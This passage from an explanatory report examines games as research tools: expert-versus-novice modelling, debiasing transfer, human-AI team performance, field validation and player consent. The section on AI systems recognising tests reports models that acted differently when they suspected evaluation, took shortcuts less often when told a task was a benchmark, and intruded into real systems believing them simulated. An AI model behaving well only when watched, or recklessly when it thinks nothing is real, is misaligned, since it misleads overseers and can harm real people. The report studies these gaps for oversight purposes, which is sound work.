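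The table shows how the researchers varied the difference between novices and experts. It gives the weights for one of the two pilots; the weights for the other were 0.01 higher. The fourth column is *w*/(1 − *w*), the amount of turning a novice would accept for one more unit of distance. For experts, this amount is always 8.1.

| Novices compared with experts | Expert *w* | Novice *w* | Turning accepted by novices | Did 1,000 novice records improve the modelling method? |
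|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.89 | 0.89 | 8.1 | Yes |
| Slightly different | 0.89 | 0.88 | 7.3 | Yes |
| Very different | 0.89 | 0.80 | 4.0 | No |

With only 100 novice records, neither method improved on using the expert records alone. The averaging method apparently benefited from 1,000 records even when novices were very different, probably because it does not assume that novices and experts want the same things.

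The study used computer models in place of both novice and expert pilots, and the researchers chose how much the two groups differed, which the designer of a real game would not know. One version of the modelling method also started from a prior estimate centred on the true weights. The study therefore shows when novice data would be useful, but not whether real novices are similar enough to real experts. A designer could investigate this by having a few experts play the same game and estimating their weights separately.

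### From training to work

For training games, the question is whether players use what they learned when they return to their jobs. Norige told MIT News that games "could make novices into experts faster". Faster progress is harder to measure at work than within a game.

Sirius, a programme run by the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid several teams to build games that reduce cognitive biases such as anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a single piece of information. *Iterative Design of Serious Games* (2021) describes two phases, each covering three biases and including three rounds of experiments. One session with a game had a medium-to-large effect on players' bias. GamesBeat's *Get ready for serious games that improve your judgment* adds that in some studies players had improved further when retested later, and attributes this to their experience in everyday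 life. Familiarity with this kind of test could also explain the improvement. People who have just played a game about bias may be more on their guard against it than an analyst on an ordinary working day.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether a game that teaches people to avoid confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, improved their decisions outside the game. Of 290 graduate students, some played the game before solving a business case and others afterwards, and they were not told that the case was related to the game. Those who had played first chose the inferior, bias-confirming solution less often. This is better evidence of transfer than a test given straight after the game. But the course schedule, rather than random assignment, determined who played first,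 and a classroom case has much lower stakes than a real business decision.

### AI systems that recognise a test

In 2022, LessWrong readers objected that an AI system might notice it was in a game, though they were mostly thinking of future systems. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes models that broke into real systems while mistakenly believing they were in a simulation.

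In a game like Encultured's, a system that behaves well because it suspects a test will look safer than it is, while one that behaves recklessly because it thinks nothing is real may look worse than it would in ordinary use. The Anthropic incidents show that researchers still cannot excuse reckless behaviour, because the system may one day mistake a real setting for a simulated one.

### Teams in games and in other experiments

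Games make up a small part of the research on people working with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment had measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. For each result, the researchers calculated roughly

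*g* = (average together − average of the better one alone) / standard deviation.

On average, people and AI together did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). They did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). AI usually helped people, but in many tasks AI alone would have done better than the two together.

Much depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, *g* averaged 0.46, and when the AI did, it averaged −0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. The difference may arise because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. AI systems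 have improved a great deal since these experiments, so the AI is now probably better than people at many more tasks.

The Minecraft rescue experiments, in which advisers did not significantly raise scores, are reasonably consistent with this pattern. Many other game results are hard to compare with it. Hanabi and the Forced Coordination kitchen in Overcooked require two players, so nobody can measure how well a person does alone. The closest equivalent is Roessling and colleagues' comparison in Overcooked, where mixed teams also did worse than the better of the two uniform pairs.

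Agreement between games and other experiments doesn't show that either predicts what happens in workplaces. Many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled also used short, artificial tasks, so they could share the games' weaknesses.

### Checking games against the outside world

One remedy is to vary the game. Testing Overcooked agents in new kitchens revealed that some had only memorised the old ones. But adding more kitchens cannot show how a player would behave when other people depend on the result, or whether an AI system that cooperates well in the game would also do so in a hospital ward.

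A matched field study tests this more directly by measuring the same people on similar decisions in the game and at work. For example, researchers could have 20 air traffic managers play a game, then ask supervisors who don't know the scores to rate their work over the following months. If the correlation between scores and ratings were 0.5, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77, so the scores might predict performance at work very well or hardly at all. A clear answer would take more people, but experts are scarce and their time is expensive, so several laboratories might have to pool their results.

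*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI's agents acted in safety tests and in real use when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the score substantially in opposite directions.

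This finding is a problem for Encultured's proposed challenge, because Encultured would have told every laboratory that entered what the challenge was for. A system told that people will judge whether they endorse its play has the information that Hsu and Arnesen found to matter, and the laboratory could also train it for the challenge.

Other models may react to less specific hints. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that it describes as very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt also said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. A comparison between tests and real use can therefore go out of date with the next model, which gives developers reason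 to keep monitoring systems after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes an approach that combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

Researchers without field data can at least state which conclusion they would defend. Seater, for example, said he trusted his players' purchases only for the mission as modelled. Researchers should describe the players, the decision they faced, and how the missing feature most likely to change the result would change it. For a rescue game, they might write that players had no fear of injury, so real teams would probably enter dangerous rooms less often. They should also include the scoring rules, because players exploit them.

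### Players as research subjects

Encultured's plan would have made research subjects of people who came to have fun. In the principles it published in 2022, the company promised to keep the game open to experiments and to prevent any AI characters in it from suffering, but it did not mention the players' consent. Players of commercial games usually agree to data collection by accepting licence terms that few read. Agreeing to have a match recorded also doesn't mean agreeing to play with an experimental AI that might deceive or bully other players.

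Full disclosure can interfere with what researchers want to measure. People who know which teammate is an AI may test its limits, as some apparently did in Overcooked, and if they mention the experiment in the game's chat, the AI may learn about it too. Researchers could instead ask players beforehand whether they are willing to meet AI systems without further notice, keep everyone else on separate servers, and explain afterwards what happened. The data would come only from people who had agreed, who may be unusually tolerant of strange teammates. This makes the sample less representative, but getting players' consent is a good enough reason to accept that.

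Removing names from the records doesn't always protect players. In the ASIST bomb-disposal data, one person played 131 times, and a regular teammate might recognise them from the dates and style of play. Some records are sensitive too. One of the advisers in the rescue experiments used survey answers about players' anxiety, and a soldier might not want a commanding officer to see those answers. Researchers can reduce the risk by collecting less, as Lincoln Laboratory did when it left the players' words out of its speech records.

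Withdrawing from a study is also harder when researchers use the records to train an AI system. They can delete a player's recordings on request, but a model already trained on them will still reflect that person's play unless someone retrains it without them. Players need to know this before their first game.
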